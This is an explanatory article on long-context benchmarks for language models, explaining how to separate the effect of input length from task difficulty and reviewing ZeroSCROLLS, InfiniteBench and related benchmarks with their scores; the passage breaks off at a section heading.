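# Long-context benchmarks and the problem of separating input length from task difficulty

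## What it means to measure the effect of input length

Long-context benchmarks test how well language models use very long inputs, such as a novel or a year of meeting transcripts. Researchers use them to compare models and to find out whether a model that can handle two pages can also handle two hundred. Models often score worse on the longer inputs. The extra text may itself make a model worse at a task it could do on a shorter input, or the longer inputs may come with harder tasks. Many well-known benchmarks do not allow the kind of comparison needed to tell these two explanations apart.

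### Tokens and context windows

Input length is the number of tokens a language model receives for one question. Tokens are the units into which a program called a tokenizer splits text. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a guide for Gemini developers, a token can be a single character such as "z" or a whole word such as "cat", and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. The same text can have a different input length with a different tokenizer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the specification page for a model released in September 2026, equates one million tokens with roughly 555,000 words on Anthropic's current tokenizer and about 750,000 on its older ones. At those rates, a 100,000-word novel takes about 133,000 tokens in an older Claude model and 180,000 in a newer one.

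The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model accepts at once. The earliest models of the current type accepted a few hundred, as Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues note in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (2024). By late 2026, windows of about a million tokens had become common among leading models. Claude Fable 5.1 has one, and Google lists 1,048,576 tokens for Gemini 4 Argon, shared among input, intermediate reasoning and output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can fill at most 922,000. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) reports a million tokens for the Chinese developer's newest model. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) announces a larger window of four million tokens.

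These figures are limits on how much input a model accepts. If an input exceeds a Claude model's window, the system returns an error. If it fits, the model processes it, but the answer may not draw on the right part of it. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* says that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows, which it calls "context rot". *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) likewise separates the ability to accommodate a long input from the ability to reason over it. Researchers have to test how well a model uses its window, because the specification gives only the window's size.

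### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with known answers and a rule for scoring a model's replies. Usually each task yields one score, and the headline number is the average of those scores. *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020), an early benchmark for long inputs, averages five accuracy figures. The standard Transformer, the design behind most current language models, scored 36.37, 64.27, 57.46, 42.44 and 71.40, which average to 54.39. BigBird, a variant that needs less computation on long inputs, had the best average, 55.01. It scored below the standard Transformer on three of the five tasks, but its gains on the other two were larger.

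An average like this can rank models, but it hides where they differ and cannot show how input length affected any of them. Most single scores have the same limits. Subquadratic reports that SubQ Savant scores 92.6% at four million tokens on RULER, a program-generated test, and 68% on LongBench v2, whose questions people wrote about documents, dialogues and code. The gap between the two scores doesn't measure the effect of length, because the tasks are different. Showing whether length lowered the RULER score requires comparing it with the same model's score on short versions of the same questions.

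### The length effect

Suppose a text contains the line "Bake the plum cake for 40 minutes", and the question is how long the plum cake bakes. In one version the line appears in an input of 1,000 tokens, a page or two of text, and in another it appears in 100,000 tokens, about as much as a novel. The question, the line that answers it and the reasoning required are the same in both, and only the amount of unneeded text differs. If a model gets 95 out of 100 such questions right in the short version and 80 in the long one, the added length has lowered its accuracy by 15 percentage points.

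The length effect is the change in a model's score when only the input length changes and everything that bears on the answer stays the same. If S(L) is the percentage of a set of questions that a model answers correctly when the input is L tokens long, the effect in the example is S(100,000) − S(1,000), or 80 − 95 = −15 points. The score on the short version, S(1,000), is the base score. A low base score makes the effect hard to see. For example, a model that gets 55% of true-or-false questions right on a short input is already close to guessing, so a longer input can hardly lower its score.

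Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, set out what such a comparison requires. The passages a model needs must be the same at every length, and the added text must not contradict them or interfere with the reasoning over them. The experimenter must also control where the needed passages appear in the input, because a model may find a fact more easily at the end of a text than in the middle, and the effect of position could then be mistaken for an effect of length. The facts should be new to the model, because a model that learned an answer in training can give it without consulting the input, which could hide a length effect. Levy and colleagues also kept their questions easy enough for models to answer most of them correctly before any text was added, which avoids the problem of low base scores.

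Summarising does not fit this scheme. Requests for a one-page summary of a short story and of a novel can use the same words, but they set different tasks. The novel has more characters and events, the summary has to leave out a far larger share of them, and judging what matters takes more knowledge of the whole. Most of the additional text is relevant to the summary, so removing it would change the task. If a model summarises the novel less well, the cause may be the novel's length, the harder selection, or both. Researchers call this confounding, which means that two causes vary together and their effects cannot be separated. Levy and colleagues criticise earlier long-input benchmarks for varying the length and the task at once.

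### What else can make a long input hard

The evidence is the text a model needs to answer a question, which for the plum cake is one line. Padding is text that a researcher adds only to make the input longer, such as chapters of a detective novel before and after the recipe. A distractor is unneeded text that resembles the evidence and that a model can mistake for it, such as a recipe for an apple cake that bakes for 55 minutes. An input of 100,000 tokens of cake recipes is as long as one of 100,000 tokens of detective fiction, but the recipes contain dozens of wrong baking times. If a model does worse among the recipes than it did with the one line alone, some of the loss may come from confusion between similar facts rather than from length. In a needle test, named after the needle in a haystack, a researcher hides a short fact in long unrelated text and asks the model for it.

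Questions also differ in how much evidence they need, which Goldman and colleagues call scope, and in how hard that evidence is to find, which they call dispersion. They illustrate both with the Wikipedia article on New York City. Asking for the city's population has small scope and low dispersion, since one easily found snippet answers it. Counting the syllables in the article has the largest possible scope, because every word counts, but low dispersion, because nothing is hard to find. Determining whether the mayor was elected before or after Hurricane Sandy takes at least two snippets from different parts of the article, so its dispersion is higher. Explaining what makes the city prominent in the world has both large scope and high dispersion. Dispersion in this broad sense includes difficulty caused by obscure wording. A narrower sense, how widely the evidence is scattered through the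 input, is easier to measure, and Qin and colleagues later gave it a formula.

Qin and colleagues add a property they call reasoning depth, which is the number of steps from the evidence to the answer when each step depends on the one before. Their example is a question about which of two films came out first. Looking up the two release dates counts as one level, since neither lookup depends on the other, and comparing the dates is a second. A third film would add another lookup but would not increase the depth.

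All four questions about New York City are asked about the same article, so input length can't explain why a model gets the first right and the last wrong. Goldman and colleagues conclude that grouping tasks by length alone is unproductive. They point out that summarising a book and finding one year's earnings in a long financial report both count as long-context tasks but have little else in common.

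Padding meant only to lengthen an input can also change the properties. Padding can go before or after a single piece of evidence, but with two pieces it can also go between them, which increases dispersion as well as length. To separate the effects of length and dispersion, a researcher has to decide where the padding goes and report results for each placement separately.

### From split words to whole documents

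Tay and colleagues at Google built *Long Range Arena*, one of the first widely used benchmarks for long inputs, to compare model designs rather than to measure the effect of input length. A standard Transformer's memory use grows with the square of the input length. By 2020 researchers had proposed many designs that used less memory, but they had tested nearly every one on a different set of tasks. *Long Range Arena* provided the same six tasks for all of them, with inputs of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Three tasks used images, given to the model as a string of pixels, and one used nested operations on lists of numbers. The other two used language: judging whether a film review was positive or negative, and whether one research paper cited another.

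Film reviews are short, and Tay and colleagues lengthened them by splitting the text into bytes. A byte corresponds to about one English letter, so "cat" becomes three units where a tokenizer may produce one. Models without prior training scored in the high 80s on these reviews when given whole words, but in the mid 60s when given characters. The reviews and the correct answers were the same, but a model that receives letters must also learn which strings of letters form words, which Tay and colleagues say makes the task considerably harder. The drop of about 20 points therefore combines the effect of longer input with the effect of this added difficulty.

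One pair of their tasks comes closer to a clean comparison. In Pathfinder, a model must decide whether a dashed line connects two circles in an image of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 units. Path-X poses the same problem in an image of 128 by 128 pixels, or 16,384 units. The designs scored between 66.6% and 77.1% on the small images, and none of them learned anything on the large ones. The rule for a correct answer is the same in both tasks, but the images differ and the models learned each task from scratch. The result therefore shows that long inputs made training fail, but not what happens when a model that has already mastered a task is given a longer version of it.

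*SCROLLS* (2022), a benchmark from researchers at Tel Aviv University, Meta AI and other institutions, rejected this artificial lengthening and used seven existing datasets of long documents instead. It argued that *Long Range Arena* cut its texts off at 4,000 bytes, fewer than 1,000 words, and so left out the distant connections that occur in naturally long writing.

| Dataset | Task | Average input (words) | Average answer (words) | Scoring |
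|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContractNLI | Decide whether a confidentiality agreement supports a statement | 1,706 | 1.4 | Exact match |
| Qasper | Answer a question about a research paper | 3,629 | 11.4 | Word overlap |
| QuALITY | Answer a multiple-choice question about a story or article | 4,193 | 10.3 | Exact match |
| SummScreenFD | Write a recap of a television episode from its transcript | 5,598 | 99.6 | ROUGE |
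| GovReport | Summarise a government report | 7,886 | 492.5 | ROUGE |
| QMSum | Summarise what a meeting transcript contains on a given query | 9,497 | 69.7 | ROUGE |
| NarrativeQA | Answer a question about a book or film script | 51,653 | 4.6 | Word overlap |

ROUGE measures how many words and word sequences a model's summary shares with a human-written one. The headline score averages the seven results, so it combines percentages of exactly correct answers with degrees of overlap. The average input grows thirtyfold from the first row to the last. The document type, task, answer length and often the scoring rule also change, so the difference between a model's scores on ContractNLI and NarrativeQA could come from any of these changes.

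SCROLLS states that "length alone is not enough" to make the benchmark challenging, and it looks for evidence that answers depend on distant parts of the input. It takes each pair of neighbouring words in a reference answer, finds where the pair first occurs in the document, and computes how far apart these locations are. They are often hundreds or thousands of words apart. This is an early measure related to dispersion, but a rough one, since an answer can use different words from its source. QuALITY provides another sign that questions vary in difficulty at similar lengths. On half of its questions, most people who had only skimmed the text chose the wrong answer.

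Tests built from natural documents resemble real use, but they give researchers less control over length. Goldman and colleagues observe that such tests are difficult to extend once they exist. A researcher can add detective fiction around the plum cake recipe until it fills the context window, but a government report has a fixed length. ZeroSCROLLS (2023) and InfiniteBench (2024), which used natural documents to test newer models on longer inputs, had the same limitation.

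## ZeroSCROLLS and InfiniteBench: how they were built and what they found

ZeroSCROLLS appeared in May 2023 and InfiniteBench in February 2024, by which time several developers offered context windows above 100,000 tokens. InfiniteBench's inputs are accordingly longer, averaging more than 100,000 tokens in nine of its twelve tasks, while nine of the ten ZeroSCROLLS tasks average under 11,000 words. InfiniteBench also mixes natural documents with program-generated tests. Developers have long since replaced the models in both original studies, but the results still show what the tasks measured and where the scoring went wrong.

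### Ten tasks without training data

SCROLLS supplied training examples for every dataset, which researchers used to adapt a model to each task before testing it. By 2023, general-purpose models such as ChatGPT could attempt a new task from a written instruction alone, known as the zero-shot setting. *ZeroSCROLLS* (Shaham et al., 2023) therefore provides only test questions and small validation sets. Each task has a fixed instruction that describes the task and the answer format. Each task also has at most 500 test examples, which limits the cost of running commercial models.

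ZeroSCROLLS takes six of its ten tasks from SCROLLS, leaving out only the seventh SCROLLS dataset, ContractNLI. Two more tasks come from other existing datasets, SQuALITY and MuSiQue. In SQuALITY, the model summarizes a short story in response to a particular question about it. In MuSiQue, the model receives 20 Wikipedia paragraphs and a question that requires facts from several of them. For 100 of the 500 MuSiQue questions, the paragraphs do not contain the answer, and the model should reply that the question is unanswerable.

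| Dataset | Task | Average input (words) | Examples | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Combine facts from Wikipedia paragraphs | 1,749 | 500 | F1 |
| Qasper | Answer a question about a research paper | 3,531 | 500 | F1 |
| QuALITY | Answer a multiple-choice question about a story or article | 4,248 | 500 | Accuracy |
| SQuALITY | Summarise a story in answer to a question | 4,971 | 260 | ROUGE |
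| SpaceDigest | Give the share of positive hotel reviews | 5,481 | 500 | Exponential similarity |
| SummScreenFD | Write a recap of a television episode | 5,663 | 337 | ROUGE |
| BookSumSort | Put chapter summaries in order | 6,840 | 500 | Concordance index |
| GovReport | Summarise a government report | 7,273 | 500 | ROUGE |
| QMSum | Summarise a meeting in answer to a query | 10,839 | 281 | ROUGE |
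| NarrativeQA | Answer a question about a book or film script | 49,384 | 500 | F1 |

Shaham and colleagues created SpaceDigest and BookSumSort themselves, to test whether a model can combine information from an entire input. A SpaceDigest input contains 50 reviews of one hotel, without their star ratings, and the model must state what percentage are positive. The correct answer comes from the hidden ratings, with four or five stars counted as positive and one or two as negative. The dataset leaves out three-star reviews because they could be either. Judging one review is easy. Five people who each read 100 reviews, in groups of ten, made eight mistakes in total. The difficulty lies in judging all 50 and keeping count, so the task has a very large scope.

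In BookSumSort, the model receives shuffled summaries of the chapters or parts of a novel, play or long poem and must restore their original order. Shaham and colleagues selected 125 books and removed wording that would reveal a summary's position, such as a chapter number or a remark that the play is opening. The model therefore has to infer the order from the plot, for example by placing a wedding after the couple's first meeting. The researchers shuffled each book's summaries four times to make 500 examples, each with 3 to 86 summaries.

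### How ZeroSCROLLS scores an answer

The ten tasks use five measures, all on a scale from 0 to 100. For multiple-choice questions, the measure is accuracy, the percentage of correct choices. For the four summarisation tasks, ZeroSCROLLS takes the geometric mean of three ROUGE scores, which compare the model's summary with a human-written one. The scores measure overlap in single words, in pairs of neighbouring words, and in the longest sequence of words that both summaries contain in the same order.

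The other question answering tasks use F1, the harmonic mean of two proportions: the share of words in the model's answer that appear in the reference answer, and the share of words in the reference answer that appear in the model's. Suppose the reference answer to the plum cake question is "40 minutes" and a model replies "The plum cake bakes for 40 minutes". The usual calculation ignores "the", which leaves six words, and two of them match. The proportions are 2/6 and 2/2, so F1 is 50 on a 100-point scale. A model that replied "40 minutes" would score 100, although both replies give the same baking time.

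The concordance index for BookSumSort is the percentage of pairs of summaries that the model puts in the right order. Four summaries make six pairs, so a model that swaps only the last two gets five right and scores 83. A random order scores 50 on average.

SpaceDigest needs a measure that gives partial credit for a close number. If p is the true share of positive reviews and q is the model's answer, both written as fractions, the exponential similarity is

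score = 100 × 2^(−10 × |p − q|)

Suppose 38 of the 50 reviews are positive, so p is 0.76. A model that answers 66% is off by 0.10, which makes the exponent −1 and the score 50. An answer of 56% is off by 0.20 and scores 25, because each additional 10 percentage points of error halves the score. If a model mistakes two positive reviews for negative ones, it answers 72% and scores about 76.

### The 2023 results

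GPT-4 had the highest average score on ZeroSCROLLS, 41.7, followed by Anthropic's Claude with 39.1 and ChatGPT with 34.0. The paper compares them with a naive baseline, which uses simple strategies that require no understanding of the text. For summaries it copies a random stretch of the document, for MuSiQue it always replies that the question is unanswerable, and for SpaceDigest it always answers 50%.

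| Dataset | Naive baseline | ChatGPT | Claude | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovReport | 22.6 | 21.3 | 24.2 | 26.3 |
| SummScreenFD | 6.7 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 17.3 |
| QMSum | 6.7 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 18.5 |
| SQuALITY | 10.5 | 20.4 | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| Qasper | 6.1 | 49.3 | 52.3 | 50.7 |
| NarrativeQA | 2.1 | 25.1 | 32.6 | 27.6 |
| QuALITY | 26.6 | 66.6 | 84.8 | 89.2 |
| MuSiQue | 20.0 | 27.1 | 36.1 | 41.1 |
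| SpaceDigest | 45.0 | 49.1 | 61.6 | 62.8 |
| BookSumSort | 50.0 | 49.8 | 47.4 | 60.5 |
| Average | 19.6 | 34.0 | 39.1 | 41.7 |

Similar scores can mean different things on different tasks because the baselines differ. GPT-4's 60.5 on BookSumSort is about 10 points above the score for a shuffled list, while its 50.7 on Qasper is almost 45 points above the baseline. On GovReport, ChatGPT scored below the random stretch of text. This reflects how ROUGE works more than how well ChatGPT summarizes, because ROUGE rewards shared words and a government report shares much of its vocabulary with any summary of it. BookSumSort accounts for half of GPT-4's lead over Claude in average score. Without it, GPT-4 averages 39.6 and Claude 38.1.

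GPT-4 came close to human performance on QuALITY, where people score 93.5, but not on SpaceDigest. Shaham and colleagues put human performance on SpaceDigest at 93.3, based on readers who judged ten reviews at a time. The models had to judge 50 reviews per answer, which may explain part of the gap.

GPT-4 led Claude by 2.6 points overall, but Claude beat it on NarrativeQA and Qasper. GPT-4 also lost to Flan-UL2, a much weaker open model, which scored 56.9 on Qasper and 51.3 on MuSiQue. Shaham and colleagues found that, in a sample of 200 answers, Claude had used the form the instructions requested in 191 and GPT-4 in only 71. A correct answer in the wrong form loses points under F1, as the plum cake example shows, so GPT-4 probably found the right information more often than its scores suggest. Its overall lead over Claude may also have been larger than the scores show.

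### InfiniteBench's novels, scripts and software

*∞BENCH* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced InfiniteBench, or ∞Bench, the first benchmark with an average input above 100,000 tokens. It has 3,946 examples in twelve tasks, with inputs averaging about 200,000 tokens. The tasks include realistic ones based on novels, scripts and software, and synthetic ones that use program-generated text.

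| Task | What the model must do | Average input (tokens) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| En.Sum | Summarise an English novel | 103,500 | 103 |
| En.QA | Answer a question about an English novel | 192,600 | 351 |
| En.MC | Choose among four answers about an English novel | 184,400 | 229 |
| Zh.QA | Answer a question about a Chinese novel | 2,068,600 | 189 |
| En.Dia | Name a masked character in a script | 103,600 | 200 |
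| Code.Debug | Find the function that contains an error | 114,700 | 394 |
| Code.Run | Work out the result of a Python function | 75,200 | 400 |
| Math.Find | Find, for example, the largest number in a list | 87,900 | 350 |
| Math.Calc | Give every intermediate result of a long sum | 43,900 | 50 |
| Retrieve.PassKey | Find a five-digit number in irrelevant text | 122,400 | 590 |
| Retrieve.Number | Find a ten-digit number with repeated digits | 122,400 | 590 |
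| Retrieve.KV | Look up the value that belongs to a key | 121,100 | 500 |

Zh.QA, which uses Chinese novels, has fewer than 5% of the examples but almost half of the text. Without it, the average input would be about 121,000 tokens rather than 200,000.

Zhang and colleagues wrote questions that a model should not be able to answer from a single passage. Some require aggregation, such as adding up all the money a character spends on lunch. Others require filtering, such as finding the colour of the dress a character wore at her second meeting with another character. To answer, the model must distinguish that meeting from the first and third. These questions have greater scope or dispersion than a simple lookup, but the amount varies by question and the benchmark does not record it.

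A model may already know a novel, or a discussion of it, from training, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the names of the main characters and other prominent entities with unrelated ones in the text, questions and answers. They left a few novels unchanged because the models did not recognise them.

Replacing names does less to disguise a novel than it seems to. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025), a public leaderboard from Stanford University, reproduces one of the altered novels, Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*, with Mrs Ramsay renamed Mrs Bronwyn and her son James renamed Seb. The rest of the opening is intact, including the expedition that depends on the next day's weather. A model trained on the book could recognise it and draw on memorised details of the plot. The reference summary also calls the novel's third part "The Kindergarten" instead of "The Lighthouse", and a model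 summarising the story would be unlikely to use the altered name.

In En.Dia, the model reads a film or drama script with one occurrence of a character's name masked and must identify the character. If the script has fewer than 100,000 tokens, the input also includes other scripts as padding.

For Code.Debug, Zhang and colleagues took software packages of 64,000 to 256,000 tokens, joined all the files of each into one text, and put one deliberate error into a single function. The errors are blatant, such as an unclosed bracket, an infinite loop or a call with the wrong number of arguments. In a first trial no model could find even the unclosed brackets, so in the final version the model is given the names of four functions and has to pick the one with the error. This is much easier because the model has to inspect only four functions rather than a whole package. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge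 that a search tool could find many of the answers, and they ask users not to use one.

### The generated tasks

Three of the six generated tasks test retrieval. For Retrieve.PassKey, which comes from earlier work, Zhang and colleagues put a random five-digit number in irrelevant text at one of 59 evenly spaced positions, with ten examples for each position. Retrieve.Number uses ten digits with repetitions, such as 9998877762, because models lost track of repeated digits in early trials. In Retrieve.KV, the input is a long list of pairs of random codes, and the model must give the code paired with a given key. All the pairs look alike, so the wrong ones are easier to confuse with the answer than the irrelevant text in Retrieve.PassKey is.

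In the other three tasks, the model must compute something. Code.Run supplies a long program made of small Python functions that add or subtract a number and may call one other function. If func_0(x) returns func_1(x) + 4 and func_1(x) returns x − 1, then func_0(3) is 6. Each example requires following a chain of 2 to 10 calls, and the length of this chain is close to what Qin and colleagues call reasoning depth. The functions outside the chain are irrelevant but have the same format as the ones the model needs. In Math.Find, the model must find the median of a long list of numbers, or one of the three largest or three smallest. This requires considering the whole list, just as SpaceDigest requires considering every review.

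Math.Calc was the hardest task. The model receives a very long series of additions and subtractions and must write down the running total after each one. Its score depends on how many totals it gets right before its first mistake. The answers are as long as the inputs, about 44,000 tokens on average, so the task tests writing long outputs as much as reading long inputs.

### The 2024 results

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Kimi-Chat from China's Moonshot AI, and YaRN-Mistral, a small open model that other researchers had adapted to inputs of 128,000 tokens. The scores below are from the first version of their study, released in February 2024.

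| Task | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Kimi-Chat | YaRN-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve.PassKey | 100.00 | 97.80 | 98.14 | 92.71 |
| Retrieve.Number | 100.00 | 98.14 | 95.42 | 56.61 |
| Retrieve.KV | 89.00 | 65.40 | 53.60 | 0.00 |
| En.Sum | 14.73 | 14.45 | 17.93 | 9.09 |
| En.QA | 22.22 | 11.97 | 16.52 | 9.55 |
| En.MC | 67.25 | 62.88 | 72.49 | 27.95 |
| Zh.QA | 23.06 | 10.53 | 18.62 | 16.98 |
| En.Dia | 8.50 | 46.50 | 11.50 | 7.50 |
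| Code.Debug | 39.59 | 2.28 | 18.02 | 0.76 |
| Code.Run | 23.25 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Math.Find | 60.00 | 32.29 | 12.57 | 17.14 |
| Math.Calc | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 45.63 | 37.06 | 34.73 | 19.96 |

All four models found the passkey in more than 90% of cases, and GPT-4 never missed it. The three retrieval tasks contribute over half of GPT-4's average score, and it averaged only 28.7 on the other nine tasks. Difficulty can vary greatly even at nearly the same input length. YaRN-Mistral's score fell from 92.71 on the passkey task to 56.61 when the number had ten digits, and to zero when the irrelevant text resembled the evidence.

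Claude 2's second place also depends on one task. It finished 2.3 points ahead of Kimi-Chat, and its 35-point advantage on En.Dia more than accounts for that lead. Zhang and colleagues found no clear winner among the three commercial models on the novels.

Some of the low scores may reflect the same answer-format problem as in ZeroSCROLLS. Guessing among four options would average 25%, but on Code.Debug Claude 2 scored 2.28% and YaRN-Mistral 0.76%. Any reply that does not give one of the options counts as wrong, so scores this far below chance suggest that the models seldom gave a usable answer. The scores are therefore weak evidence about whether the models could have found the error.

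The instructions also made a large difference. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to think step by step on Code.Debug, it got 15.74% right. When they told it to locate the four functions, repeat their code and only then look for the error, it got 39.59% right (37.06% in the conference version of August 2024). They call this technique context recalling, and suggest that a model may do better if it repeats the relevant information before reasoning about it, even though the input already contains it. That is plausible, but 15.74% is below chance, so the second instruction may have helped partly by producing more valid replies.

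The 39.59% also appears in the main table, and with the first instruction GPT-4's average would have been two points lower. YaRN-Mistral's instruction also asked it to repeat the code, but it could not have benefited from the improved wording because its settings allowed only five tokens of output on this task.

Earlier research had found that some models overlook information in the middle of a long input, a pattern called "lost in the middle". Zhang and colleagues looked for it in Retrieve.Number, Retrieve.KV and En.Dia and found no consistent trend. GPT-4 did better with early answers on Retrieve.KV and with late ones on En.Dia. Position hardly affected Claude 2, while Kimi-Chat and YaRN-Mistral did best when the answer was near the end. Zhang and colleagues note that the earlier study used other models, other tasks and inputs of at most 16,000 tokens, and they suspect that the pattern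 appears only with certain combinations of task and model. Their own evidence is also flawed, because Kimi-Chat's sharp drop in the middle of Retrieve.KV occurred because truncation had removed the answer from the input.

Testing GPT-4 at this length cost about 5,000 US dollars. The team had no API access to Claude 2 or Kimi-Chat, so they entered the examples into the companies' websites by hand. For Claude 2, this took three people several weeks.

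### Use in 2025 and 2026

Newer models have made some of the tasks easy. Mai and Attia included En.MC and En.Sum in their September 2025 comparison. On En.MC, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 97%, which leaves almost no room for later models to improve. The weakest model, GPT-4.1 nano, scored 72%, about the same as the best model of early 2024. The 2024 and 2025 scores are not exactly comparable, because Mai and Attia used 100 questions and excluded novels longer than about 128,000 words.

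Summarisation scores show no such progress. The best score on En.Sum in 2025 was 17.6, from Meta's Llama 4 Scout, while Kimi-Chat had reached 17.93 on a closely related version of ROUGE more than a year earlier. Models that learned to answer nearly every question about a novel's plot very likely got better at summarising it too. ROUGE probably does not capture the improvement, because two good summaries of a novel can share few phrases. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) excluded summarisation from its benchmark for this reason.

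Mai and Attia also found that their ranking closely matched the same models' ranking on general ability tests, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Models that do well on long inputs usually do well on short ones too, so a high score may reflect general skill as much as the ability to handle length.

Researchers have mostly tested the leading models of 2026 on other benchmarks. Huang and colleagues compared 26 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, without using any task from ZeroSCROLLS or InfiniteBench. They describe ZeroSCROLLS as one of several suites that cover many tasks at moderate lengths, and InfiniteBench as long enough but lacking a consistent way to show how scores change with length. For most of their own tasks, they required inputs that could be extended, and they tested each model at fixed lengths from 8,000 to one million tokens.

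HELMET, a later suite, reuses InfiniteBench's questions about novels. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives HELMET results for a new open model at up to 64,000 tokens. *Instella* (2025), a report on an earlier model of the same family, still scores the multiple-choice questions by exact match, but uses another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge the open answers against the reference. That should remove most of the penalty for a correct answer in an unexpected form.

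Researchers now use both benchmarks mainly to test new techniques on small open models. *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses six ZeroSCROLLS tasks to evaluate a method that adjusts a small part of a model's weights while the model processes a document. The method raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 33.4 to 43.2. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) tests a similar technique on ZeroSCROLLS, and *BEAVER* (2026) uses the benchmark to test a method that shortens the input before the model receives it.

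The unmodified Qwen3 models in Mei and colleagues' study had some strange scores. The 8B version got 90.5 on QuALITY, slightly more than GPT-4 in 2023, but only 20.1 on Qasper, less than half of GPT-4's score. Letting it write out its reasoning first lowered its QuALITY score to 71.8, while the same change raised the 4B version's score from 40.8 to 76.1. Qwen3-1.7B beat the 8B version on Qasper. These reversals suggest that the instructions and the form of the replies still heavily influence the scores, and they make it unsafe to compare ZeroSCROLLS scores across studies.

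Averages on InfiniteBench have a similar problem, because many studies use only some of the tasks. *LongAct* (2026) reports that its training method raised the average of a version of Qwen3-8B from 46.68 to 49.39. These averages cover only six tasks, including the two easiest, so they aren't comparable to GPT-4's average of 45.63 on the full benchmark. On the same six tasks, GPT-4 averaged 54.5 in 2024.

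Researchers who develop memory-saving methods use InfiniteBench especially often. As a model processes a text, it stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache. *Moment-KV* (Jana, Nishad and Singh, 2026) estimates that 100,000 tokens take up nearly 13 gigabytes in a model with eight billion parameters. Researchers try to shrink the cache or use only part of it at a time, and they need to know how much accuracy they lose. *Token Sparse Attention* (2026), which addresses the related problem of computing time, also tests its method on InfiniteBench.

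In *TailorKV*, Yao, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3.1-8B on nine InfiniteBench tasks. The model averaged 44.0 with the full cache, 42.6 with their own compression method, and 18.3 with StreamingLLM, an older method that keeps only the beginning of the text and the most recent tokens. Every run used the same questions and documents, so differences in task difficulty cannot explain the gap. The comparison shows how much each compression method lowers the score, but not how input length affects it.

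Most of that gap comes from retrieval, where the score fell from 99.6 with the full cache to 3.2 with StreamingLLM, because StreamingLLM had usually discarded the number the model was asked to find. On the mathematics task, the score was 34.0 with the full cache and with every compression method, so evidently losing most of a long input does not affect the score on that task. Jana and colleagues used only one InfiniteBench task, En.Sum. They chose it because its answers are long, about 1,100 tokens on average, and their method compresses what the model stores while it writes.

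## Why scores on natural documents do not reveal the effect of length

ZeroSCROLLS and InfiniteBench contain both short and long inputs, but a drop in scores on the longer ones cannot be attributed to length alone because the questions change too. Levy and colleagues criticize ZeroSCROLLS, among other benchmarks, for this reason. Many models also received only part of the longest documents, and some could answer questions without reading the documents.

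### Different tasks at different lengths

In InfiniteBench, GPT-4 found the passkey every time in inputs that averaged 122,400 tokens, but it scored 0.01 on Math.Calc, where the inputs were shorter, averaging 43,900 tokens. The scores differ because finding one number is far easier than keeping a running total of a long sum.

Across the twelve tasks, scores tend to be higher on those with longer inputs. GPT-4 averaged 24.3 on the six tasks with the shortest inputs and 66.9 on the six with the longest. This doesn't mean that length helps, because Zhang and colleagues made the three easy retrieval tasks longer than the arithmetic ones, and the opposite choice could have reversed the trend.

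The form of the answer also affects scores. En.QA and En.MC use the same set of English novels, and their inputs average 192,600 and 184,400 tokens. GPT-4 scored 22.22 on En.QA, where it had to write the answer, and 67.25 on En.MC, where it chose among four options. The scores differ by 45 points even though the inputs are almost the same length.

### Longer documents bring different questions

Comparing long and short inputs within a single task keeps the instruction and the scoring rule the same. Researchers still group InfiniteBench questions by length within a task. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the 229 En.MC questions into bands by the length of the novel, from 70,000 to 746,000 tokens, and uses them to compare methods that reduce the computation needed for long inputs. Every method gets the same questions within a band, so the comparison between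 methods is sound, but comparing bands is less informative because each has different novels and questions.

Longer documents can have easier questions. A long detective novel may mention the detective's limp thirty times and a short story only once, so a question about the limp may be easier to answer from the novel. The way people write questions can strengthen this effect. According to *ZeroSCROLLS*, the writers of the NarrativeQA questions worked from Wikipedia summaries of the books and films. If a summary of a long book is about as long as a summary of a short one, it has room only for the most prominent events, which the book probably mentions often.

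The language of the documents can also change with length. For *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) used language models to write questions about 103 English and Chinese novels, again with the help of encyclopedia articles. Novels under 128,000 tokens have about 8 questions each, and those above 512,000 tokens have about 15. The English novels average 8 questions each and the Chinese ones 20, which suggests that the longest band contains a larger share of Chinese novels. Longer encyclopedia articles about longer books could also explain the increase in questions. If the share of Chinese novels does rise with length, a model weaker in Chinese would score lower on the longest novels even if length had no effect.

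Documents also differ in genre. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) presented NoCha, a benchmark about 67 books, nearly all of them fiction published in 2023 or 2024. Readers of the books wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim about the same event or character. A model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly, so random guessing scores 25%.

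| Genre | Average length (tokens) | Average accuracy of six commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | 133,000 | 56.4% |
| Contemporary | 115,000 | 46.8% |
| Speculative | 148,000 | 38.8% |

Speculative fiction, which includes invented worlds, is both the longest genre and the hardest for the models. Sorting the books by length would therefore make some of the genre's difficulty look like an effect of length. Historical novels would make length look less harmful, because they are longer than contemporary ones but easier.

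### Splitting the observed gap

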